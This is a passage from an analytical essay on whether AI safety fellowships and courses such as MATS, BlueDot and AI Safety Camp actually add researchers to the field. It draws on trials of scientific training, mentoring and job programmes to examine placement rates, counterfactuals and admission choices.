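That comparison is more convincing because it doesn't depend on who chose to return. It doesn't refute the earlier study outright, since the funders, grants and citation measures differed. But the evidence that people leave after a near miss is much stronger than the evidence that those who remain improve. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against putting obstacles in the way of junior scientists.

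### Two or three years in a laboratory

The studies so far mostly concern people who had already chosen research. An NIH programme during the Vietnam War is more informative about whether training can draw people into research, because many of its applicants could easily have become ordinary doctors.

Young American physicians were then subject to the draft. The NIH's Associate Training Program let a small number of them meet the obligation by doing research under senior scientists, usually for two or three years, and often caring for patients as well. Several alumni later won Nobel Prizes, including Robert Lefkowitz and Harold Varmus. Like a placement rate, this doesn't show that the programme caused their success, because the NIH could choose from the country's best medical graduates, who might have done well in research anyway.

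Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness tried to separate the effect of training from the effect of selection in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*. They studied 3,075 physicians who applied between 1965 and 1975, and compared those who attended with others who passed the first screen but did not get a place. They weighted the comparison group to resemble the participants on recorded characteristics, such as medical school and academic honours.

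Participants were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training, and less likely to leave research later for purely clinical work. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary of the study, also reports that they published and won grants at higher rates. Their time at the NIH had a lasting influence on what they studied, and many continued to do the kind of research they had learned there, which linked laboratory work with patient care.

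This effect is large and lasted through whole careers, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from funding cutoffs. After the first screen, NIH scientists interviewed applicants, looking for the curiosity and commitment that make someone stay in research. Weighting cannot remove differences that the interviewers noticed but the files did not record. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than a doubling, although selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference.

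The draft may also have made the effect larger than a similar programme's would be today. It brought in able people who had no firm plan to do research and gave them a strong reason to try it for years. Doctors who didn't get a place often had to spend those years in military medicine, far from a laboratory. A 12-week fellowship can do much less to change the careers of people who already read alignment papers in their spare time.

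### A mentoring workshop for women economists

Only one of the academic programmes here, CeMENT, chose participants by lottery, which it did because it had more applicants than places. The American Economic Association began this mentoring workshop in 2004 for women in junior faculty jobs. Participants spent about two days in small groups with senior women from their field, who commented on their research. The groups also discussed publishing, grants, teaching and how to get tenure, the permanent post that American academics are either granted or refused after several years.

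Francine Blau, Janet Currie, Rachel Croson and Donna Ginther published interim results in 2010 as *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* After five years, the women from the first workshop averaged three more publications and 0.4 more grants from the two main federal science funders than the control group, and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in a top journal. These estimates are imprecise because they come from a single cohort. When the first two cohorts were combined, the effects after three years were smaller.

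In a 2020 follow-up of more cohorts, the same economists found that women offered a place were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's leading economics departments. These outcomes are public facts, so the result is harder to dismiss than a survey of how useful participants found their mentors.

The effect seems large for a two-day workshop. The workshop may have worked by starting relationships, with mentors and among the women in each group, that continued long afterwards. Specific advice may also have helped, since someone who learns in her second year what a tenure committee looks for has time to act on it. The organisers offered all of this together, so the trial can't show which part mattered. It also can't show that mentoring brings new people into a field, because every participant already had an academic job.

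### Careers advice for people who want to help animals

Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find effective work in animal protection, has run two of the very few randomised trials of mission-driven career support. Like people in AI safety, its applicants had a cause they wanted to work on, and the charity tested whether it could help them do so.

One trial tested a single careers call of about an hour. The other tested an online course of about nine weeks that taught ideas about effective advocacy and ended with help writing a career plan. In each trial, a random half of the applicants received an invitation, and the rest received an apology saying that the charity could not provide the service.

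| | Advice call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course; 42 finished |
| Staff time to set up and run | About 15 weeks | About 10 weeks |

Six months after applying, people answered a survey about their attitudes, career plans, career actions and how much good they expected to do. In the call trial, the share who said they had found a new role in which they could do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher than in the control group. The increases were similar for joining a directory of advocates and for talking about their careers in depth with several people. The course seemed to affect plans more, and the share reporting a substantial change to their long-term plans was about 10 points higher than in the control group. Neither service clearly changed attitudes. The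 charity had predicted better results but still found these impressive.

Many people never answered the follow-up survey, and more of them were in the control group. A lottery makes two groups comparable at the time of the draw, but uneven dropout can make them differ later. Suppose that 30 of 100 people in each group change jobs, so the service has no effect. In the invited group, 70 people reply, including 28 of the job-changers, so the measured rate is 28 ÷ 70 = 40%. In the control group, 50 reply, including 15 of the job-changers, so the measured rate is 15 ÷ 50 = 30%, and the service appears to have helped one person in ten.

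The bias can also go the other way. If rejection annoys everyone except the most committed, the people in the control group who still answer will be unusually likely to have changed jobs, and a useful service will appear to have no effect. The economist David Reinstein, who had advised the charity, commented that the people left in the two groups differed in traits recorded before the lottery, a sign that dropout had not been random. He recommended calculating the effect under the best and worst assumptions about the missing people, but warned that the resulting range would be very wide.

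Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence for the services, but the trials were too small to show that they failed. With 67 people in each group, a trial would miss a real increase from 30% to 40% about three times out of four, even if everyone answered the survey.

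The charity also looked up participants on LinkedIn between seven and 13 months after they had applied, and compared their roles with those they had held at the start. This avoids the dropout and the risk that participants answer favourably out of gratitude. The charity thought the results were promising for both services, but it describes the ratings as subjective and the period as too short for many people to have carried out their plans. Reinstein suggested repeating the exercise later with an outside rater who did not know which group each person had been in, as in the Polish trials.

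The two services can't be ranked either, because applicants for calls tended to be more familiar with effective altruism, the movement behind much of this work, than applicants for the course. The charity guessed that the course was slightly better value because an extra participant costs almost nothing, but Reinstein thought the evidence was too limited to support the comparison.

### Money, mentors, prestige and advice

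Larger awards do not reliably produce more research. In a companion paper, *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that a standard NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to about one extra publication over five years. They had found the same gain for the postdoctoral fellowship, which cost around $120,000 for two years in 2018.

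The likely reason is that established scientists can replace a lost grant. The R01 awards that Wang and colleagues studied averaged $1.3 million over five years. Among the scientists who stayed in the system, near-misses received only $270,000 less from the NIH over those years than winners did. A stipend should make the most difference to people who have no other way to fund their research time, such as an engineer with a mortgage who would have to leave a salaried job. A doctoral student with a funded place may just replace one source of income with another.

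Prestige helps the person who has it, but the field may gain little. The Dutch council awards a limited number of mid-career grants, so when a researcher wins one because of an earlier award, someone else goes without, which economists call displacement. The same could happen if AI safety employers used a well-known fellowship to choose between equally good candidates. The fellow would get the job, but the number of people working in the field would stay the same.

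The evidence for mentoring is stronger, but it comes from programmes that combined mentoring with other support. The physicians' programme and the economists' workshop both kept more people in research, and the Polish mentoring trial raised the share of women working in technology. The physicians also got years of paid research, the economists got a group of peers, and the Polish mentors made introductions to employers. An AI safety fellowship that offered each fellow just an hour a week with a researcher would provide only part of what these programmes did.

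Advice is the cheapest kind of help, but also the least certain to work. If the animal charity's calls led one more in ten of the people invited to a new role, its 68 invitations produced about seven such moves for 15 weeks of staff time, or roughly two weeks each. Few fellowships could match that, but the trial was too small to distinguish an effect of this size from no effect.

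## What do AI safety programmes know about their own results?

AI safety programmes know a fair amount about where their alumni work, but much less about how many of them would be working in the field without the programme, because hardly anyone has compared alumni with similar people who did not take part.

Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, documented the gap in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). She audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic fellowship. She used AI to search for their published results, then checked every figure against the live page. Of the 17:

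- none had published a comparison group of any kind
- none had fixed its measures of success before a cohort started
- one had published a full cost per outcome
- two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims
- two had printed caveats alongside their headline figure

She estimates that at least $70 million has been spent on such programmes so far. She notes that Kairos had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

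ML4Good was not among the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. In a comment on the audit, ML4Good said the assessment included a response rate, an estimate for people who had not replied and a full cost per outcome. Staff had also chosen the outcome measures before sending the survey. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

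### What the headline figures count

Most of the published results are placement rates. The programmes calculate their own, and Christopher Clay produced one for nine fellowships together in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, using 647 LinkedIn profiles. The figures look alike, but they cover different people and different jobs:

| | Figure | Share of whom | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
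| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 alumni who replied, out of about 157 | Working or interning on AI alignment or control, or doing alignment research independently |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Alumni | Having gone on to work in AI safety or security |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% | Graduates, number not given | An "impactful role" within six months, not defined |
| Clay, nine fellowships | About 80% | People who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn | Clay's own judgement of who worked in AI safety |

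(Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

Thomas-Walters found LASR Labs's 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship, a policy programme, published its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters also found organisations giving different placement rates on different pages, which she attributes to old figures staying online after staff had updated the evidence.

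MATS has published more than most. In 2024 it surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts, and 46% replied. Of those 72 people, MATS reported that 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently. The total of 78% is about 56 people. Nobody knows from the survey what the other 85 or so alumni were doing. If none of them worked on alignment, the true rate was

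56 ÷ 157 = 36%

and if all of them did, it was

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 = 90%

The true rate was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field are less inclined to answer a survey about it. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each alumnus worked. That would largely make up for the missing survey responses, since most people's employers are publicly known.

The 29% who were working independently are harder to classify. Some had grants and a research plan, while others may have been between jobs. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and was starting to doubt that it was worthwhile. An evaluator who counted only people working or interning for an organisation would report 49%.

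Another figure in the survey overstates how many alumni accepted jobs because it leaves people out, as BloomTech's placement rates did. Among alumni who had got past a first interview and gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, but only 54% of respondents had got past a first interview. If those who gave no details accepted offers at the same rate, about 35% of all respondents had accepted one (0.54 × 0.64). Some of the rest had not been looking for a job, because they had gone back to a doctorate or were starting an organisation.

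Later figures for MATS are similar to the 78%. Longterm Wiki's *MATS ML Alignment Theory Scholars program*, a machine-written reference page, repeats a figure of 80%, and MATS now gives 75%. The newer definition covers AI security as well as safety, so the three figures can't show whether placement has risen or fallen.

A job at an AI company may also have little to do with safety. Only one of the 72 respondents said they were working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni in such jobs replied too late for MATS to count them, and including them raises the share from 1.4% to 4.1%. One of the jobs was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a new model. Clay similarly estimates that, across the nine fellowships, about 4.5% work for leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

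### People who move from one fellowship to another

Clay's profiles are better evidence on how people move between programmes than on how many stay in the field. Clay found that 72 of the 647 people (11.1%) had done another fellowship after the one he was studying, and 80 had done one before it. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% at MATS and 20.2% at ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge.

Clay thinks the overall share looks inefficient, because he had picked programmes that ought to lead straight to a job. A commenter replied that some people may need six months of mentoring and support instead of three, and both could be right. The figure probably understates how common repeat fellowships are, because the profiles include people who were still on a fellowship and had not yet had the chance to do another.

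The same data confirm that some people are counted in more than one programme's placement rate. Thirteen people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Clay thinks people often leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, so the real numbers are probably higher.

Clay's estimate that 80% still work in AI safety deserves less weight. He produced it quickly with AI tools and his own judgement, had no formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the estimate directional. People who leave the field may also drop a short fellowship from their profiles, so his sample could miss them. He calls the counterfactual the "Golden Egg" among the questions his data might help answer, and has asked for collaborators to work on it.

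### Who would have entered the field anyway?

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* goes further than a placement rate by comparing what people were doing before and after the course. It covers all 342 people who received an offer, so it doesn't count only those who finished or replied. Staff used applications to see what people were doing at the start, then looked them up online and surveyed them in January 2024. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety had risen from 18 to 123, or 36% of the group.

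BlueDot checked what each of the 105 people behind the rise had written when applying. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety, and BlueDot claims only to have sped them up. The other 20 had planned another career or had no plan, and BlueDot counts them as people it added to the field. These 20 are about 6% of those offered a place. The full rise of 105 would therefore be far too high as a measure of the course's effect, and BlueDot doesn't present it as one.

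The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £440 per student. That is about £1,400 for each of the 105 people who entered the field, but £7,500 for each of the 20 people the course added to it.

The figure of 20 could be too high. BlueDot first attributes "most of the 20" to the course and then, in its conclusion, all 20. ChatGPT also came out between the applications and the follow-up, and it led many people with no earlier interest in AI safety to take the subject seriously, perhaps including some of the 20.

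But it could also be too low. Many people who say they want to change career never do, so some of the 85 might have dropped the idea without the course. Comparing people's plans with what they later did is still better than asking them afterwards whether a course changed their lives. This comparison also means that Thomas-Walters slightly overstates the case in claiming that programmes assess the counterfactual only through self-reports.

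Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with a colleague, was more pessimistic. Thomas-Walters quotes him as writing in 2024 that organisers will never know which steps people took because of a course, since those who sign up are already interested. That is true if organisers follow only their own students, but they could find out by comparing those students with equally interested people who did not get a place.

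### How AI Safety Camp's 21 researchers became eight

The most detailed attempt to estimate a counterfactual concerns AI Safety Camp, one of the field's least-funded programmes. Its organisers paid Arb Research, a consultancy, $10,000 to assess the camp's impact, and Holton and Yagudin published the result in January 2024. Arb's two directors disclosed that they were alumni of the camp. Sam Holton investigated independently, although the directors and the organisers could comment on a draft.

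Holton examined the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for people to have published something since. He found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. He then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might well have published anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

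The survey gave a much wider range. Only 24 people replied, about a tenth of everyone who had taken part in any camp. Four of the 24 (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. Holton settled on 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence.

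The cost per new researcher follows from dividing the budget by the number of people added. The organisers had proposed spending between $60,000 and $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants:

| | 10 new researchers a year (10%) | 5 new researchers a year (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of $60,000 | $6,000 each | $12,000 each |
| Budget of $300,000 | $30,000 each | $60,000 each |

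Most of this tenfold range comes from the difference in budget rather than from how well the camp works. The budget accounts for a factor of five and the success rate for a factor of two. The calculation also assumes that a budget five times larger would fund the same number of participants and produce the same results. At the survey's lowest success rate, 1.6%, the larger budget would come to nearly $190,000 per researcher.

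The success rate is less certain than the range of 5% to 10% suggests. Eight people out of 101 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The count also depends on a judgement about prior experience, which could make it too low or too high. It would exclude a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, and include a keen newcomer who would have published a paper anyway. The initial search also accepted later publications on AI in general, so some of the 21 may not have been doing safety research.

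Holton had expected nearly everyone to be heading into the field already, and was surprised to find clear cases of people who had changed course. His estimate of 7.9% is close to BlueDot's 6%. Both programmes take people at an early stage, and both estimates count those with no previous record or plans as the people the programme added. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but this shared assumption could make both estimates wrong in the same way.

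Holton and Yagudin compared the camp's cost with grants for people teaching themselves AI safety research, which averaged $53,000 for a year. They concluded that the camp would cost about the same or less per new researcher, even if every grant produced one. They warned that the grants and the camp reach people at different stages. They also did not judge the quality of anyone's research, so they counted a person with one minor paper the same as the founder of a research group.

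### Measuring skills on the last day

ARENA has a narrower aim than MATS or AI Safety Camp, which is mainly to teach. For the course that ran in London in January and February 2026, ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before it began and again on the last day. Out of ten, they rated their own ability as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 |
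| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 |

Beginners often misjudge what they know, so ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. About as many thought they had rated themselves too high as too low, so the average gain is probably not just the result of participants underrating themselves at the start. The gain still measures only confidence, and participants gave their final ratings just after finishing a course they rated 9.7 out of ten for enjoyment.

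The survey took place too early to show much about jobs. Four participants were in hiring processes for technical AI safety roles, and one of them said this was a direct result of the course. Nearly all the others were applying or planning to. But three of the 29 were already AI safety researchers when they arrived, and many of the others had probably decided to change career before they applied to the course. ARENA's report includes no follow-up after the course and doesn't give its cost.

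### Do alumni credit skills or connections?

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis of the results, prepared to help MATS design a later cohort, concludes that alumni attribute the programme's benefits mostly to connections and a stronger CV, and name skills less often. The analysis also includes a table of their answers:

| What alumni credited | Number of people |
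|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills rank first, and the written conclusion makes sense only if CVs, connections and references count as one category. Even then, some people probably named more than one of them. Skills also came out ahead in MATS's 2024 survey, where 49% of respondents said the programme had helped their job applications through skills and 38% mentioned having something to show employers. At ARENA, 14 of the 29 participants named skills or knowledge as their most valuable gain, while 12 named connections and 12 named confidence.

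These answers show what people valued, which may differ from what got them hired. A fellow can see her coding improve but may never learn that an employer opened her application because of who her mentor was. In the Polish trials, mentoring seemed to work mainly through contacts.

A more serious problem with the 2025 analysis is that its employment figures are inconsistent. In the text, between 50% and somewhat over 80% of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort. In the table, which covers 106 of the respondents, the range is 83% to 100%. The table also lists about four-fifths of the same people as working at leading AI companies, including all 18 from the most recent cohort. Someone on Anthropic's safety team could reasonably count in both groups, but four-fifths is hard to believe because most alumni in Clay's data who were still in AI safety worked for nonprofits.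 The most likely explanation is a mistake in coding the answers, so these percentages are best ignored. According to the analysis, the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and the survey should be treated as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

### The programmes' reply: getting people there sooner

MATS objects that its critics are judging it against a goal it doesn't have. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, replied to Thomas-Walters that the main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. MATS therefore deliberately picks the strongest applicants. Kidd argues that these applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option.

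Kidd had made the case at greater length in response to Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp. He wrote that becoming a competent researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, so newcomers have to learn it by working with one of the few experienced mentors. Without a programme like MATS, a typical junior researcher would apply for a grant, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

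Speeding people up can be worth a great deal. Suppose that 80 fellows start AI safety jobs as soon as their fellowship ends, and that without it the same 80 would have started 18 months later. Three years on, the fellowship has no effect on the number of people in the field. But the field has gained

80 × 1.5 = 120 years of work

A course that brought in ten people who would never have entered the field otherwise, and who each stayed for ten years, would add 100 years of safety research. Kidd also expects AI that matches human abilities within a few years. If he is right, a year of research now is worth more than a year in the 2030s, and many of those 100 years would come too late to matter.

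The argument depends entirely on how much time a programme saves, and there is very little evidence on that. If each of the 80 fellows saved only five weeks, the gain would fall from 120 years of work to about eight. Five weeks is close to the saving estimated by ARENA's participants, who thought that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks on average, against four weeks on the course. That estimate covers only time spent learning, and the participants were guessing about something they had not done. One who said he would not have succeeded remotely might never have finished.

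MATS's 2024 survey asked alumni how much the programme had sped up their publications, rather than their careers. Ten per cent said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In answer to another question, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" can mean almost any probability. BlueDot says it accelerated the careers of 85 people but doesn't estimate by how much.

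Kidd's point that applicants had nowhere better to go suggests only that MATS was their best option. This is a weaker conclusion than he draws, because their second-best option might have led to the same job a month later. He has also said that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find good alternatives. If so, they should enter the field noticeably later than fellows, and MATS could check whether they do.

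Thomas-Walters points to different evidence in the 2024 survey, where 30% of alumni said they would have come without any stipend. She argues that people that determined are the most likely to have entered the field without MATS, so MATS may be crediting its programme with results that come from good selection. That is possible, but the answer could equally mean that they thought the mentoring was worth several months of unpaid work. Medical students, for example, pay to train, and few of them could become doctors otherwise.

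Some benefits would not show up in a placement rate or in the average time saved. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". This is a self-report, but a founder knows how his organisation came together, so it is more informative than a tick-box answer. One new organisation can also employ more people than the small effects on a whole cohort would add to the field. Another commenter on the audit pointed out that a selective fellowship saves employers work by screening candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service, even if the programme adds nobody to the field.

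### Evaluations that nobody else can read

Funders may know more than the public does. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and published none of these investigations. He expects that it has done the same for its other large grantees. Julian Hazell, a member of its staff, wrote in *Why I'm excited about AI safety talent development initiatives* (2025) that the returns on these programmes surprised him when he examined the numbers.

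Kidd thinks such investigations could be better than independent ones, because judging a programme's impact takes a detailed understanding of AI safety research that few people have. He would welcome capable independent evaluators, but says they are hard to hire. He is probably right that judging whether an alumnus's research mattered takes this expertise, since researchers disagree even about whether some of the field's best-known techniques have made AI safer. But finding out how many fellows and rejected applicants have AI safety jobs does not.

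A funder with expertise in AI safety could still make the errors that LaLonde found. Outsiders can't tell how reliable Coefficient Giving's conclusions are without knowing what it compared MATS's alumni with.

Thomas-Walters observed that the organisations with the most money shared the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd says the camp did this because it was struggling to raise money and needed the evidence, whereas better-funded programmes had little reason to pay for it. He also points out that MATS, the richest of these programmes, publishes a lot of data.

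If Kidd is right about the incentives, programmes will publish comparisons when funders ask for them. Coefficient Giving has said that applicants to one of its careers funding rounds varied widely in how they tracked their results, and that it was considering a project to set clearer standards.

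## Whom should a programme admit?

If funders compare programmes by placement rate, programmes have a reason to admit the applicants most likely to get a job, who are often not the ones a place would help most.

### Two applicants for one place

Suppose a fellowship has one place left. Applicant A already publishes on interpretability and will probably have a career in AI safety even without the fellowship. Applicant B is a software engineer who knows nobody in the field.

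| | Chance of an AI safety career without the fellowship | With the fellowship | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Applicant B | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

A fellowship that admitted 100 people like A would have a placement rate of 95% and add five careers to the field. With 100 people like B, its placement rate would be only 50%, but it would add 30 careers. If all these careers are equally valuable, B should get the place.

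But A may be a much better researcher. Admitting A is the better choice if

0.05 × (value of A's career) > 0.30 × (value of B's career)

which means that A's career must be worth more than six times B's. That can happen in research, where a few people produce much of the important work. The admissions team would have to see the difference in advance, though.

The fellowship might improve A's career as well as make it more likely. Suppose either career is worth 1 without the fellowship, and good mentoring raises the value of A's to 1.26. The gain from admitting A is then 0.95 × 1.26 − 0.90 ≈ 0.30, the same as for B. If mentoring improves both careers by the same proportion, admitting A produces the larger gain only when the improvement is more than about 56%.

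A programme can also improve a career by starting it sooner. If the fellowship got A into the field 18 months earlier and didn't speed up B, A would be the better choice provided their careers would otherwise last less than about six years. Ryan Kidd of MATS expects human-level AI within a few years, so it would be consistent for him to prefer people like A. Someone who expects today's recruits to do useful work for decades should lean towards B.

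### A floor and a ceiling

*Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* (Tessler, Bangser and colleagues, 2014) reports that all four WorkAdvance providers, not just Per Scholas, tried to exclude both people who were not ready and people too well qualified to gain much. Only one applicant in five was eligible and qualified.

Applicants had to pass a test of reading and maths, which Katz and colleagues put at between sixth- and tenth-grade level, depending on the provider. They also had to earn less than $15 an hour and have a family income below twice the federal poverty line. Staff seldom rejected anyone on a hunch, and most people who did not enrol either withdrew or failed the academic test. Those admitted were far from certain to succeed without help. More than a third had been out of work for at least seven months, and a quarter had a criminal conviction.

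Staff also screened for motivation, and Tessler and colleagues think this may help explain why so many people took part. About 12% of those who started skills training dropped out within six months, which is low for this group.

AI safety fellowships set a minimum standard for admission but usually no maximum. MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates show a commitment to its mission and a record of research or relevant skill, and nothing in that description would count against applicant A.

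### When the government rewarded placement

Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the US government judged local training centres by participants' employment and pay when they left the programme and again 13 weeks later. A centre could improve these figures by admitting people who would have found work anyway, a practice economists call cream-skimming.

In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) used the national JTPA lottery to test whether the targets tracked the programme's real effect. A lottery reveals average effects for groups but not for individuals, so they sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling, time since their last job and training centre. They estimated JTPA's effect on each group over 18 and 30 months, then compared it with the group's results on the official measures.

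The groups' measured outcomes had essentially no correlation with how much they gained from the programme. Among women, the groups with higher wages on leaving tended to have gained less. Among men, a few of the employment measures were positively correlated with gains. No measure explained more than about 12% of the variation in effects between groups, and the 13-week checks usually predicted those effects less well than the results on the last day.

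Part of the weakness is noise, because the estimated effect for any one group was imprecise. But four of the six earlier studies that Heckman and colleagues list reached much the same conclusion. One of the four compared Job Corps centres ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centres ranked in the bottom third. The lottery showed no systematic difference in how much they helped people. A funder who ranks AI safety fellowships by placement rate relies on the same kind of comparison.

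The study most favourable to short-term measures covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. The trainees had similar backgrounds and took the same training for the same job, whereas JTPA offered many services to all sorts of people. A fellowship with a single track may be closer to the home health programme, so its placement rate may be a somewhat better guide than JTPA's was. But short-term measures work badly when people keep investing in their skills afterwards, as when a fellow leaves to start a doctorate and at first looks like a failure.

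JTPA centres that picked promising applicants, a practice known as cream-skimming, were not passing over people who would have gained much more. This conclusion rests on the economists' assumption that training did not change people's rank in earnings, so that a woman with median earnings after training would also have been at the median without it. On that assumption, women from the 20th to the 90th percentile all gained about $800 over 18 months. The bottom fifth gained nothing, because they had no earnings either way.

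An AI safety fellowship has more to lose from cream-skimming than a job retraining programme does. Applicant A already has a 90% chance of entering the field, so a fellowship can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points. Retraining has no such limit, because a well-paid worker's earnings can rise by as much as a badly paid worker's.

Recognising people like B may be difficult. Heckman and colleagues cite two studies in which caseworkers could not predict who would benefit from training, and note that caseworkers hear little about long-run outcomes. Most fellowship staff never learn what became of the applicants they rejected, so they have no better feedback. They can at least look for evidence of a high starting point, such as published safety papers, contacts in the field or a competing offer. But applicants will stop mentioning competing offers once they learn that these count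 against them.

### What MATS's selection data can show

For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS, which made about 120 offers. A language model screened the applications, then scored the remaining applicants on research, technical and soft skills. The roughly 600 people with the highest scores could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. An unsigned analysis of selection at MATS, dated 10 May 2026, covers this round and several earlier ones. It belongs to the same project as the alumni survey analysis with the inconsistent employment figures.

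Its best-known result concerns a coding test that applicants to the three previous cohorts took. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows:

| Cohort | How often an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one | Correlation between test score and mentor's rating | Fellows with a score and a rating |
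|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

A test unrelated to admission would give 50% in the first column of figures. The test predicted who got in, but not whom mentors rated highly. The three correlations average about −0.09, with a plausible range of roughly −0.24 to +0.06. The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight.

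The data are weaker support for that advice than they appear, because only people who got in have ratings. Correlations measured among people already selected tend to be too close to zero, a problem called range restriction. Most fellows had good scores, and a small difference between two good scores is less informative than the difference between a good score and a bad one. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.4 with performance among all applicants, and that fellows' scores vary half as much as applicants' scores. If MATS selected on the test alone, the correlation among fellows would be

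(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ √(1 − 0.4² + 0.4² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.21

A narrower range of scores would only shrink a positive correlation. Trade-offs in admission can wipe it out. Take four equally common kinds of applicant, with invented figures for how well each would do as a fellow:

| | Performance out of 10 | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong coder, strong research record | 8 | Yes |
| Strong coder, weak research record | 6 | Yes |
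| Weak coder, strong research record | 6 | Yes |
| Weak coder, weak research record | 4 | No |

Among all applicants, strong coders average 7 and weak coders 5. Among those admitted, the averages are 7 and 6, because weak coders got in only if they had other strengths. If the admitted applicants who have both coding skill and those other strengths take jobs at AI companies instead, the remaining strong and weak coders both average 6. The coding test then looks useless among the fellows, although it separated good applicants from bad ones.

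MATS's ratings offer weak evidence of such trade-offs. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Reviewers may have accepted less commitment from good coders, or good coders may have been less committed throughout the applicant pool.

The repetition across three cohorts is weaker evidence than the analysis suggests, because MATS selected on similar things each time and the same bias would have recurred. The test may still be poor, but fellows' ratings can't show whether it is.

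A small exception to the usual rules in the summer 2026 round points the other way. It sent mentors 14 applicants whose overall scores were too low to advance but who were in the top tenth on a new version of the coding test. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked five of them, and none of the 14 weakest applicants who had advanced in the normal way. The numbers are very small and reflect only what mentors thought before the fellowship began. If MATS followed these people, it would learn more about the test than it can from fellows who had to do well on everything.

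### How much can an application predict?

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports how much of the variation in mentors' ratings the application data could explain, including education, experience and reviewers' scores. The raw figures are too high, because a model with many predictors and few people will fit some of the noise. The last column applies the standard correction, assuming five predictors for the seventh cohort and nine for the others, as the description of the data suggests:

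| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | None |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 12% |

Range restriction biases the results in the opposite direction, making applications look less informative than they are. Nobody can tell from these data which bias is larger. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on American programmes that combine a medical degree with a research doctorate, and found that nothing in their applications predicted how they did on the programme or how much research they did later. Range restriction affects this result too, because the study included only students whom a selective programme had admitted.

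The ratings are also a crude measure. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. The ratings also don't measure career outcomes, such as whether a fellow spends 20 years on safety or goes on to build more powerful models for an AI company.

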